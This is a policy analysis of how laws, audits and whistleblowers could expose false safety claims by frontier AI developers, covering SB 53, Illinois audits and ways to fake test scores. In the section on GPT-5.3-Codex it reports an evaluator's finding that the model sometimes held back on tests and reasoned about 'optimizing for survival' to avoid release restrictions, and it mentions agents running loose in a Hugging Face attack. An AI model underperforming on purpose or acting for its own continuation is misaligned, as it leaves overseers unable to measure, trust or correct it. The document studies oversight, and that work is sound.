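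A sworn certificate identifies the person who vouches for a safety statement. Under California's Penal Code, people commit perjury if, under oath or penalty of perjury, they wilfully state as true something material that they know is false. An unqualified statement of something the person does not know to be true counts as knowingly false, so an officer who signs without checking also risks a perjury charge. Suppose a chief technology officer had to swear that the company ran every test in its framework on the released model and that its report includes every result. A prudent officer would first ask each team leader for written confirmation. A team leader who refused would alert the officer to a problem before release, and if the certificate later proved false, the confirmations would help investigators find out who misled whom.

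To convict someone of perjury, the state would also have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that they knew the statement was false, whereas a civil case under SB 53 requires no proof of knowledge. A perjury clause would therefore help mainly by prompting companies to check a statement before anyone signs it. It would work best for plain facts, such as which version the company tested. An officer could hardly swear that a model poses no unreasonable risk, since experts disagree about such predictions, and a prosecutor could rarely prove that the officer knew the prediction was wrong.

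SB 1047, the bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, originally required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury to a new regulator, the Frontier Model Division. In August 2024 Senator Wiener removed both the perjury clause and the regulator. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which Calvin wrote for an advocacy group that supported the bill, explains that "certifications" became "statements of compliance", which developers would send to the attorney general. The bill would create no new criminal liability, but existing law on submitting false documents to public agencies would still apply. According to the press release announcing the change, opponents had misrepresented the perjury clause, and a civil penalty was a good enough deterrent against lying to the government.

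The same amendments weakened that civil penalty. As Calvin describes them, developers would face one only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Anthropic had asked for a change of this kind, wanting the bill to hold companies responsible for causing catastrophes instead of penalising them before any harm occurred (Los Angeles Times, 2024). The bill might therefore have imposed no penalty for a false statement of compliance that the state discovered before anyone was in danger. SB 53 forbids false statements whether or not harm follows, but it does not bring back the certificate.

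### Seven cases

The company with the 20 simulated networks and the 50 percent threshold also illustrates how the rule works. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety document for a coding model, contains real examples of how a developer can disclose the limits of its tests.

*An invented score.* The company never runs the network test but reports that the model broke into 20 percent of the networks. This is a clear breach. The attorney general would have to show that the company never ran the test, most likely through missing logs or a witness, and that the score mattered. If one engineer invented the score and the managers believed it, the managers could claim good faith under the exception. The state could reply that the company is responsible for what its engineer knew, and that publishing a score without looking at any records was unreasonable.

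A safety statement can mislead by leaving out a failed test. Suppose a model exceeds the danger threshold on one of three cyber tests, and the company publishes only the other two results. It would be misleading for the company to write that the model "scored below our threshold in cyber testing". If it instead wrote that the model scored below the threshold "on the following two tests", the sentence would be literally true, and the attorney general might do better to rely on the duty to summarise every assessment under the framework. Either way, the state must prove that the third test existed. To rely on the duty to summarise, it must also prove that the test was part of the framework and was more than an informal experiment. OpenAI, by contrast, reported that it ran only 34 of the 40 challenges in one hacking benchmark because of infrastructure problems, which let readers take the gap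 into account.

A safety statement can mislead by reporting the best of many runs as typical. For example, a company might test its filter for malicious requests ten times, find that it blocks 94 percent on average and 99 percent in the best run, and report that it "blocks 99 percent". Someone who makes ten independent attempts has about a 10 percent chance of getting past a filter that blocks 99 percent, but a 46 percent chance if it blocks 94 percent. The company's claim is materially misleading, and the state would need the records of the other nine runs to prove it. On a test of dangerous ability, however, reporting the model's best performance is the cautious choice. OpenAI counted a simulated network attack as a pass if the model succeeded in at least one of 16 trials, and it disclosed that rule.

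A safety statement can be false because the developer tested an earlier version of the model. Suppose a company tests a model in March, trains it further and releases it in May with the statement "we tested this model". The statement is false if readers would take it to mean the May version, and material if the extra training could have changed the result. Version numbers in the test logs would prove that the company tested an earlier version, and rerunning the test on the May version could prove that the extra training could change the result. Vaguer wording is harder to challenge. Two outside testers examined what OpenAI called a "near-final, representative version" of GPT-5.3-Codex. A prosecutor challenging a similar description as misleading would have to prove that the developer had no reasonable basis for calling the version "representative". OpenAI also disclosed that outside experts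 had attacked one of its cyber safeguards using older models, and judged that newer ones would probably not change the results significantly.

A company can also mislead through deliberately weak elicitation, which means testing a model in a way that doesn't bring out its full ability. Suppose the company knows that its model would break into about 59 percent of the test networks with four attempts at each, so it allows three, gets 49 percent and reports a score "below our threshold". The report is literally true, but it is misleading if readers would take 49 percent as the model's full ability. To prove that, the attorney general would need evidence of what the company knew, such as an unpublished run with four attempts or a message explaining why the testers stopped at three. Without such evidence, the company could present the limit as an ordinary budget decision. The case would be weaker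 still if the company had disclosed the number of attempts.

The framework can make this case easier. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to measuring "the full extent of model capabilities". A developer that made such a promise and then deliberately held back its testers would violate its framework, and any claim of compliance would be false. Without such a promise, the state would have to rely on the general rule against misleading statements.

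*An honest report of a test on which the model underperformed.* The company tests carefully and reports a score of 20 percent, but the model performed worse than it could have. The reported score is accurate, but the statement "the model cannot break into most networks" is false. The exception protects the company unless it had good reason to distrust the score, so the attorney general would look for a warning that the company ignored. One such warning came from Apollo Research, which tested GPT-5.3-Codex for OpenAI and found that the model sometimes held back on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry. In some cases, the model's written reasoning referred to "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its release.

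OpenAI published that finding and already treated the model as high-risk in biology, so it was not relying on a low score there. A company that received the same warning and still presented a low score as proof of safety would struggle to call this reasonable, especially if it had promised, as OpenAI does in its framework, either to overcome such behaviour in its tests or to assume a cautious upper limit for the model's ability.

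Suppose a company announces at release that it will monitor all use of the model for cyberattacks within three months, and it never does. To show that the promise was false, the attorney general would have to prove that the company did not intend to keep it or had no reasonable basis for making it, perhaps because managers had already refused to fund the monitoring, and not just that the company broke it. If the promise was part of the safety framework, the state would only have to prove that the monitoring never began, since the developer must comply with its framework. A sincere promise that was made in a blog post and later abandoned would probably breach neither rule.

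### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. It was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" for cybersecurity, a category for models that could remove existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking. Within days, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards that the company's framework required. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that these safeguards are meant to stop a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

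The dispute is about how to read one table in OpenAI's framework. For a model with High cyber capability, the column of required safeguards includes protection against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" and mentions no further condition. A separate column explaining the risk describes what a model might do with this capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI argued that the safeguards were necessary only for a model with both abilities, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy.

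OpenAI wrote in a note in the system card that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous and would clarify its intended meaning in future versions. Nathan Calvin, by then general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, replied that it did not look ambiguous to him. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from April 2025, long before the dispute, gives some independent support to both views. It read the table as requiring the safeguards for High cyber capability alone, but added "probably".

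The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked long-range autonomy, because an earlier and less advanced OpenAI model already led the benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI relied on substitute tests and its internal experts' judgement, and acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust test for this ability. It also acknowledged that its monitoring of internal use, which reviewed the model's activity only afterwards, would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards against internal deployment risks.

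These admissions make a false-statement case difficult. OpenAI told readers how it interpreted the framework, what it had tested and where its monitoring fell short, so it is hard to identify a sentence that misled them. It did tell Nolan that it was "confident in our compliance" with SB 53. Even if that was wrong, the attorney general would have to overcome the exception. The column on risk gives OpenAI's reading a reasonable basis, but the Midas Project's reading is stronger because the column that sets the requirement contains no second condition.

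The state would have a better case that OpenAI failed to comply with its framework, since good faith is no defence to that claim. It would need to prove that OpenAI used the model internally on a large scale and that its safeguards fell below the required standard. The system card provides some evidence that the safeguards fell short. OpenAI could reply that it had treated the model as High only as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model met the definition of High. Separately, if the note materially changed the framework instead of clarifying it, OpenAI had 30 days to publish the modified version with a justification.

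The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public finding on the complaint has followed. In October the office said in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it was monitoring the industry's compliance with California law more broadly, but it did not mention the February complaint.

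*California Senate Bill SB1047* (California Legislature, 2024) might have prevented much of this argument. It would have required developers to state their safety requirements objectively and in enough detail for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether they had followed them. New York's original Act had a similar rule. SB 53 does not, so it is harder to prove that a developer with a vague framework broke it or lied about it.

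### What the rule reaches

California's November 2026 lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack also concerns allegedly false assurances. In the complaint, the Attorney General alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, but failed to follow its own internal policies. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the state has singled it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that the company has published detailed technical and independent reports on the attack.

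These allegations resemble the conduct SB 53 forbids, but the complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The unfair competition law forbids "unfair" or "fraudulent" business practices in general, as the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) explains. Under that law, the state can challenge a misleading assurance about a test environment without proving that the assurance concerned a catastrophic risk.

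SB 53 works best against false statements about specific facts if the company kept records. Such statements include an invented score, a concealed result, or a claim to have tested a version that nobody tested. The law is much weaker against deliberately poor testing, because the result is accurate and the deception lies in what the testers chose not to try. It barely covers an honest report of a misleading test, a sincere promise made outside the framework, or a convenient reading of an ambiguous promise.

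This gives companies a reason to be vague. OpenAI published its number of trials, the versions its testers used and the gaps in its monitoring, and critics used some of those details against it. A company that wrote only that its model "scored below our threshold" would have given them much less to check. Requiring companies to disclose such details would remove the advantage of being vague, especially if a named officer had to swear that the disclosure was complete.

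## Outside auditors and whistleblowers

SB 53 makes companies liable for false safety statements but doesn't assign anyone to check them. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objects that without a systematic way to verify compliance, enforcement has to rely on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions. ARI expects this to work only in fairly egregious cases. Events so far in 2026 support this view. Hugging Face discovered the attack on its own systems, and the Midas Project based its complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex on documents that OpenAI had published itself.

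Neither route would expose an invented score or a failed test that the company never mentioned. Exposing these requires an outside auditor with a right to inspect the company's internal records or an employee willing to report what they contain.

### What an audit examines

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) set out a detailed plan for such inspections in *Frontier AI Auditing*. An auditor would use non-public information to verify a developer's safety and security claims, and would also judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audit would cover the whole company: its models and the software around them, its computing hardware and what it uses that hardware for, and how its managers make safety decisions.

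The argument for this breadth is that an accurate finding about one model can give a false picture of the company. An auditor might find the public chatbot well controlled while staff use a more capable model with wider permissions and fewer safeguards. A company might loosen a filter a week after the test. It might also protect its public service well but store the weights carelessly, so that a thief could steal them and run the model without any safeguards.

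An auditor needs at least generous access to a model through the developer's programming interface to test it, and preferably access to a version without safeguards, to see what the model could do if those safeguards failed. The auditor also needs test logs, records of computing use, internal risk assessments, minutes of decisions and interviews with staff to check the developer's account of its own tests. The auditor should choose the tests, and the developer should not watch them or train the model on the questions. If a developer refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse conclusion, as established auditing standards provide.

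Current practice falls well short of this. According to Brundage and colleagues, outside evaluators rarely if ever see training data or a model's internal workings, and they usually get a few weeks at most, often only days. Developers and evaluators negotiate each contract privately. But there are useful precedents. For example, the research organisation METR has read the unredacted version of a developer's safety document and could then tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable.

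### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues define four levels of audit, so that readers know how much confidence a favourable result deserves.

| Level | Time and access | Can detect | Cannot rule out | Readiness and rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; tests through the programming interface; some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment | Possible now; $300,000 to $600,000 |
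| 2, moderate | Months; partial access to model internals; samples of logs; staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | Expected by mid-2026 with investment; $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years; full access to all models, records and relevant staff | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs; material misrepresentations | Tampering with the monitoring equipment; collusion between several parties | Early 2027 at best; several million dollars a year |
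| 4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams; unannounced inspections; cryptographic records | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Late 2027 at best; several million dollars a year |

The paper recommends level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Cost is not a serious obstacle to either. If a level 2 audit cost $1 million, that would be 0.2 percent of revenue for a company that only just qualified as a large frontier developer.

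Audits at both of those levels, however, are better at finding mistakes than lies. A level 1 auditor largely accepts what the company says. A level 2 auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests and checks that the audited model is the one customers use, which could expose an invented score or a test of an earlier version. But the auditor assumes that the sample is representative and that the company is not actively deceiving anyone. If a company invents five of its 100 reported test results and the auditor repeats ten at random, the chance of picking at least one invented result is 42 percent. If the company invents only the one result that matters, the chance falls to 10 percent.

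Deliberately weak elicitation is even harder to catch. An auditor who repeats a hacking test with the company's own limit on attempts will get about the same score and confirm it. Auditors therefore need to be able to change the test as well as repeat it.

### Illinois's yearly audit

Illinois is the only American state that requires frontier developers to be audited. The duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the developer must hire an independent third party each year to assess whether it has substantially complied with the Act. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with specialists in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest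 in the other, and the developer's payment to the auditor may not depend on the result.

The developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what it has published under the Act. It may require the auditor to read sensitive material on its premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. The auditor's report must describe any material deviations from the Act and the reasons for them, assess the developer's internal controls, explain the audit's methods and disclose conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs the report to certify its results, so a lead auditor who certified compliance without looking at the test logs could be personally identified if the logs later showed the report was wrong.

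The audit requirement has two weaknesses. First, the audit measures compliance largely with a safety framework that the developer wrote, so a lax framework makes a clean audit easier to get. Second, the state may not receive the most incriminating details. The developer must publish a redacted report within 30 days and send a redacted copy to the attorney general and the emergency management agency, so officials have to seek those details separately if they are also trade secrets or security risks.

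Professional practice will largely determine how deep the audits go. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that auditors must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. Hardly any exist for frontier AI, and Brundage and colleagues found no universally accepted or sufficiently detailed criteria for auditing these systems. An Illinois auditor could plausibly satisfy the statute by reading documents and interviewing managers, without testing a model.

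### California regulates the auditors first

California, by contrast, regulated auditors without requiring anyone to hire one. The Legislature had repeatedly tried to both regulate auditors and require audits. One version of SB 53 would have required yearly audits, with the results sent to the attorney general. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), bills on health systems and companion chatbots lost similar clauses. Business groups argued that the AI auditing industry was "virtually non-existent", with no settled procedures and nobody to discipline a bad auditor. The committee concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who could audit and by what standards.

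Governor Newsom signed two laws to fill that gap on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 sets up a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or carry out an audit of compliance with California's AI rules without registering. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) explains that registered auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work and must keep their reports and evidence for at least ten years. They also may not assign an audit to anyone who had material responsibility for its subject at the audited company in the previous 12 months. The state can remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

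The rule on moving in the other direction, from auditor to audited company, is much weaker. An earlier draft of the bill, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit. Frontier developers are obvious future employers for people with these skills, so an auditor could reasonably worry about offending one.

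SB 813 adds a voluntary higher tier, the independent verification organisation. To earn that designation, an auditor must show that it can assess an AI system's risks and identify suitable ways to measure them. It may accept a market-rate fee from the company it assesses, but not one that depends on the result. The state must develop grounds for suspension that include conflicts of interest, material misrepresentations and cybersecurity lapses.

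The law states that no developer has to engage a verifier or undergo an audit as a condition of doing business. Instead, it offers audited developers a modest advantage in court. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that this incentive was once much stronger. The bill originally made certification a defence to liability, and later made it grounds for presuming that the developer had taken reasonable care.

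Shrinking the legal shield was probably wise, because a strong one would have rewarded companies for finding the most lenient auditor available. But the remaining incentive mostly attracts companies that expect a good result, and a developer with something to hide can decline an audit. By contrast, a California law that Newsom signed on 10 September requires independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026).

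Newsom then accelerated both auditor laws by executive order on 18 September. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026) gives the new deadlines of 1 May 2027 for the criteria that verifiers must meet and 1 December 2027 for the register.

### The Gujarat experiment

In both states, the developer chooses and pays its auditor. A ban on fees that depend on the result does not remove the conflict of interest, because an auditor who reports problems may not get next year's contract. The best evidence on how much this conflict matters comes from factories in western India.

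Starting in 1996, heavily polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat hired private auditors to measure their air and water pollution three times a year and report to the state regulator. A plant could replace its auditor after a year. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues compared this system with a reformed one in a two-year experiment on 473 plants, published in 2013 as *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. In the experiment, 240 plants kept the old system. For the other 233, the regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a common pool. Other inspectors repeated a random 20 percent of the audits, according to *Unique study reduces pollution in India* (2013). In the second year, the auditors in the reformed system also earned a bonus for accuracy.

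Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although true emissions were typically higher. Under the new system, their reports were statistically indistinguishable from the truth, according to IGC's *Does improved regulatory enforcement reduce industrial pollution?*. False reports of compliance fell by 80 percent, according to 3ie, which supported the study. Within six months, after the state had used the new information to enforce its pollution laws, plants under the new system polluted the air and water significantly less than the other plants.

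The clustering just below the limit matters to an AI regulator because a developer whose framework requires stronger safeguards at 50 percent has a similar reason to report 49. Investigators could see the pattern because they had data from hundreds of plants. A dozen tests from one developer would be too few to show it, but over several years a regulator could check whether an auditor's clients score just under their thresholds suspiciously often.

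The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show whether random assignment, the common pool or the repeated audits had the largest effect. The commentator gulzar05 (2017) points out that the researchers raised the money for the pool, which leaves open whether a government would pay for one permanently. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, the regulator made random assignment, one part of the design, compulsory in 2015.

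### Few clients and few auditors

The Gujarat reform removed a plant's power to dismiss its auditor. AI developers have another hold over their auditors because they control access to the models. Rif Saurous, a METR staff member, told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" so that the laboratories want to keep working with them, according to CalMatters. Brundage and colleagues describe the same problem and warn that it may lead evaluators to soften critical conclusions.

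A common pool would not relieve this pressure by itself. An auditor on a guaranteed fee still needs the developer to provide test accounts, answer questions and produce logs, and would still want the company to cooperate next year. A legal right to specified access, with a penalty for obstruction, would help. The right should belong to whichever auditor the state sends, so that a developer gains nothing by giving friendly auditors fuller or faster access than critical ones.

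The market is also small. Perhaps five to eight companies fall under California's law, and Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on specialised safety evaluation of frontier AI. Auditors in other industries commonly treat a client as a threat to their independence if it provides more than 10 or 15 percent of their revenue. An AI auditor that earned all its revenue in equal fees from eight developers would get 12.5 percent from each, or 20 percent if there were only five. Specialist auditors would have to find other kinds of work or exceed the usual limit.

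Random assignment is also less effective when few organisations are competent to audit a frontier developer. If there are three, each developer has a one in three chance of drawing the same auditor again the next year. Staff will know one another, and some will have worked together. Assignment by the state would still prevent a developer from shopping for a lenient auditor, which is the more important benefit.

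AI audits are also hard to price at a fixed fee. Albergotti (2026), in *US needs nimble approach to technological governance*, reported that METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of AI tokens, because the investigators needed AI models to analyse what the agents had done. OpenAI paid the bill. The computing for this one incident cost as much as Brundage and colleagues estimated for an entire level 1 audit. An auditor on a fixed fee would save money by testing less, and one that relies on the developer to pay for computing cannot easily pursue an expensive line of inquiry that the developer opposes. A pool could avoid both problems by paying auditors a fixed fee for their time and reimbursing their computing at cost.

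Repeated audits should transfer well from factories to AI models. A developer can keep an exact copy of the model for a second auditor to run the same test on, whereas an inspector who returns to a factory measures that day's smoke, which may differ from the smoke the first auditor measured. Results will vary somewhat because a model's answers are partly random, but repeating the test enough times reduces that uncertainty. The law would have to require developers to preserve the tested version and its settings.

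Above all, AI lacks a counterpart to the pollution limits in Gujarat, where auditors measured known pollutants against a legal standard. An AI auditor may have to decide what to measure and then compare the result with a threshold the company chose. Better incentives would make auditors report their findings more honestly, but would not improve their ability to detect problems.

Brundage and colleagues list insurers, a regulator's fund and an industry levy among the options for a payment system, but do not choose one. They want progress by the end of 2026, before the market develops around the present arrangement. Anthropic also suggested government or pooled funding in its proposed federal framework of June 2026, according to the Assembly committee.

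### California's November 2026 report

Newsom's September order also asked for recommendations on stronger oversight. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026) lists the ideas under consideration, including stationing a verification organisation inside each frontier laboratory. The state's Government Operations Agency responded two months later with *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. Four outside experts advised the agency, among them Gillian Hadfield, who studies AI regulation at Johns Hopkins University, and Rob Reich, a Stanford professor and former adviser to the US AI Safety Institute.

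California would set baseline safety standards itself and require developers to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). The state would license verification organisations and could revoke the licence of any that lost its independence or expertise. It would also consider assigning these organisations to developers. *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* (UA.News) adds that verifiers would turn the standards into test procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings.

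| | Illinois, from 2028 | California, as enacted | California, as the report recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are audits compulsory for large frontier developers? | Yes, every year | No | Yes, on a continuing basis |
| Who picks the auditor? | Developer | Developer | Possibly the state |
| What does the auditor measure against? | The Act, including the developer's own framework | State law; verifiers also assess risk | Standards set by the state |
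| What does the state receive? | Redacted audit report | Verifiers' yearly reports on their own methods and funding | Unredacted findings |

Unredacted findings would do more than any other part of the plan to expose false statements, because an official could compare a verifier's result with the one the developer published. Under the Illinois act, the developer's own redactions might hide any difference.

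The report proposes only part of the Gujarat model. It suggests that the state consider assigning auditors, but companies would apparently still pay them, since it also proposes a surcharge on audit fees to fund CalCompute, a public computing service. If auditors were assigned but not paid from a common pool, a developer could not choose its auditor but might still be able to dispute invoices or delay payment.

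The report recommends an emergency shutdown power in addition to the 48-hour deadline for incident reports. State officials could order a company to halt a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that people would lose control of the model. According to UA.News, the order would take effect immediately, and the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that would suffice and lift the order once the danger had passed.

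The power to shut down a model works only if someone notices the danger in time. OpenAI says it did not know the agents were loose during the attack on Hugging Face, so no official could have ordered a halt. A verifier who tested the developer's monitoring in advance would probably have helped more than a shutdown power.

None of this is law. California's legislators return on 7 December 2026, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with them on incident reporting and shutdown authority. In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill in June that would require large frontier developers to retain a licensed verification organisation. The verifiers' reports would go to a federal centre, which could refer cases to the attorney general.

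### Objections to compulsory audits

The most immediate objection to mandatory audits is the shortage of auditors. Latham & Watkins expects few candidates to meet Illinois's requirements, because financial auditors seldom understand AI safety and AI safety researchers seldom have experience with formal audits. If demand exceeds supply, companies will buy superficial audits and cite them as proof of safety. But voluntary demand has not produced a large profession either, and firms are unlikely to train auditors for a market that may never exist. Illinois's decision to delay the requirement until 2028 is a sensible compromise, provided that someone writes standards in the meantime.

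Albergotti objects that laws like SB 813 become outdated almost immediately and that oversight of such large models may be too expensive. The criticism would be stronger if the law prescribed particular tests, but it leaves the methods to verifiers and requires the agency to revise its criteria regularly. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that the seven-member commission proposed in an earlier draft of SB 813 could not master every field in which people use AI. The final law replaced the commission with working groups, which must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. This adds expertise but also lets the companies influence the standards their auditors will apply.

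Every auditor with access to a model's weights is another person a spy could bribe or hack, and an auditor with several clients could pass secrets between rivals. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on the developer's premises, use monitored devices and form separate teams for sensitive subjects. Competitors planning a merger take similar precautions when they examine each other's confidential records. The precautions slow an audit down, and a developer could use them to obstruct one, so the law needs a quick way to settle disputes about access.

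### What whistleblowers can add

An employee may know things that no sample of records would reveal, such as why testers stopped after three attempts. A tip also makes an audit far more effective, because an auditor who can repeat only some of the tests learns which ones to repeat.

SB 53 bars a frontier developer from retaliating against a "covered employee" who reports that the developer has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The protection applies if the employee has reasonable cause to believe this and reports it to the attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with power to investigate. The developer may not use a contract to prevent such reports. A large frontier developer must also run an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. If an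 employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. According to the California Legislature's summary, the law exempts these reports from public records requests.

The definition of a covered employee includes only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who runs a model's biological weapons tests qualifies, but a data-centre technician who notices a large undeclared training run probably doesn't. California's general whistleblower law protects employees of any kind who report a breach of the law to the authorities, but it wouldn't protect the technician for reporting something dangerous that broke no law.

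The definition excludes contractors, even though developers use them for safety work such as attacking a model to test its safeguards. An earlier version of SB 53 did protect contractors, according to a California Assembly analysis. The definition also excludes former employees, whom a company can still sue over a confidentiality agreement or pressure by threatening their shares. Former employees may also be the most likely to speak out. Jefferson Public Radio described the alarm in September 2026 when a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone. The November report recommends protecting both groups. AB 1405 already prohibits registered auditors from retaliating against their own employees for whistleblowing, which matters if an audit firm wants to omit an unfavorable finding.

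Illinois uses the same narrow definition of a covered employee. Anonymity also offers limited protection in either state, because a report that mentions an unpublished test can narrow the suspects to the few people who knew about it.

### Rewards for informants

Protection against retaliation leaves whistleblowers no better off than before they reported, and they may still lose friends, promotion and the chance to work for the few other companies in the field. American securities law also pays them. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, someone who voluntarily gives the Securities and Exchange Commission original information that leads to sanctions of more than $1 million receives 10 to 30 percent of the money collected. Contractors and former employees can qualify, and informants can stay anonymous by acting through a lawyer.

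The case for copying whistleblower rewards in AI is that few people know when a company has invented a test score. Outsiders cannot tell and an auditor may miss it, but several engineers will probably know. A reward gives each of them an incentive to come forward and makes managers less confident that all of them will stay silent. The tools that Brundage and colleagues list for level 4 audits include bounties for people who disclose computing that the company has not accounted for.

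The securities formula would pay very little under current state laws. SB 53 caps the civil penalty at $1 million per violation, so the penalty for a single violation could not exceed the Dodd-Frank threshold. Without that threshold, the largest reward for one violation would be $300,000. An engineer at a leading AI company may hold shares worth far more than that, and would also risk their career by reporting. A useful scheme would need larger penalties or a reward fund that did not depend on them, perhaps financed by the fees that states can already charge developers.

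Critics of whistleblower rewards worry that employees will bypass the company's own channels, or wait for a small violation to grow so that the reward is larger. The securities rules reduce the first risk by letting an employee report internally and keep the date of that report if the tip reaches the commission within 120 days. Waiting is more dangerous in AI, where the delay might lead to a cyberattack and not just a larger fraud, so a scheme could cut the reward for anyone who held back a warning. It should also pay only for information that leads to a proven violation. Informants should have to send sensitive technical details to a secure government office, because a public description of how to defeat a model's safeguards could do more harm than the false report it exposed.

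## Technical evidence that a reported test result is real

If an engineer tells a regulator that a company invented a published score, the company will probably deny it, and the regulator will need evidence that does not depend on either side's word. Suppose the company reported that its model broke into 20 percent of a set of test networks. That report is true only if the testers used the reported model, gave it the reported test, got the reported outputs from it, and scored them by the stated rule, and a company can fake any one of these while the other three are true.

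### Four ways to fake a score

The simplest way to misrepresent which model was tested is to test an earlier or weaker version. A company can also test the right weights with different software around them. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* describes a case that Anthropic disclosed. In the system card for Claude Fable, published on 9 June 2026, Anthropic warned that the model's behaviour would silently degrade if a classifier detected someone using it to develop frontier language models. An outside tester whose work set off such a classifier would underestimate what the weights can do.

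A company can fake a test result by training the model on the questions in advance. On a test of safeguards, the model would learn to refuse those exact requests but might still answer slightly different ones. Test questions can also get into training data by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found leaked test questions in the training data of roughly half of 31 models.

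A company can fake the outputs by writing transcripts of attempts that never took place or by omitting transcripts of real ones. Trask and colleagues also cite a frontier developer that tested 27 private variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and published the one with the highest score, which was based entirely on genuine outputs.

Scoring is easy to overlook because it happens after the model has finished answering. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues gave a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 a standard knowledge exam. It scored 51.4 percent when they counted unreadable answers as wrong and 57.4 percent when they left those answers out. Both figures are defensible, but on a test of dangerous ability, counting unreadable answers as wrong would make the model look safer.

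Published evaluations differ in how much of this evidence an outsider can check. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Model Evaluation* (2026) gives the exact model identifier and states that scores come from a single attempt with default sampling settings, unless noted otherwise. Google's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Evaluation* (2026) reports that the company computed its own results on one programming benchmark with an internal version of its test software, so an outsider without that software could get a different score from the same model.

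### Logs and the five-year rule

The easiest evidence to produce is a complete log of the test. It would contain the version of the weights, the settings, every question and output, the scoring program and the time of each step. It would also include attempts that crashed or that the testers abandoned. A regulator could then rescore the outputs and count the attempts.

A company can forge a test log, and a language model can write convincing transcripts for it. But to escape detection, the forged log also has to agree with records that other staff keep for other reasons. If the log shows three attempts to break into each of 20 test networks during one week in March, the scheduling system should show chips assigned to the test that week, and the networks should have recorded the attempts.

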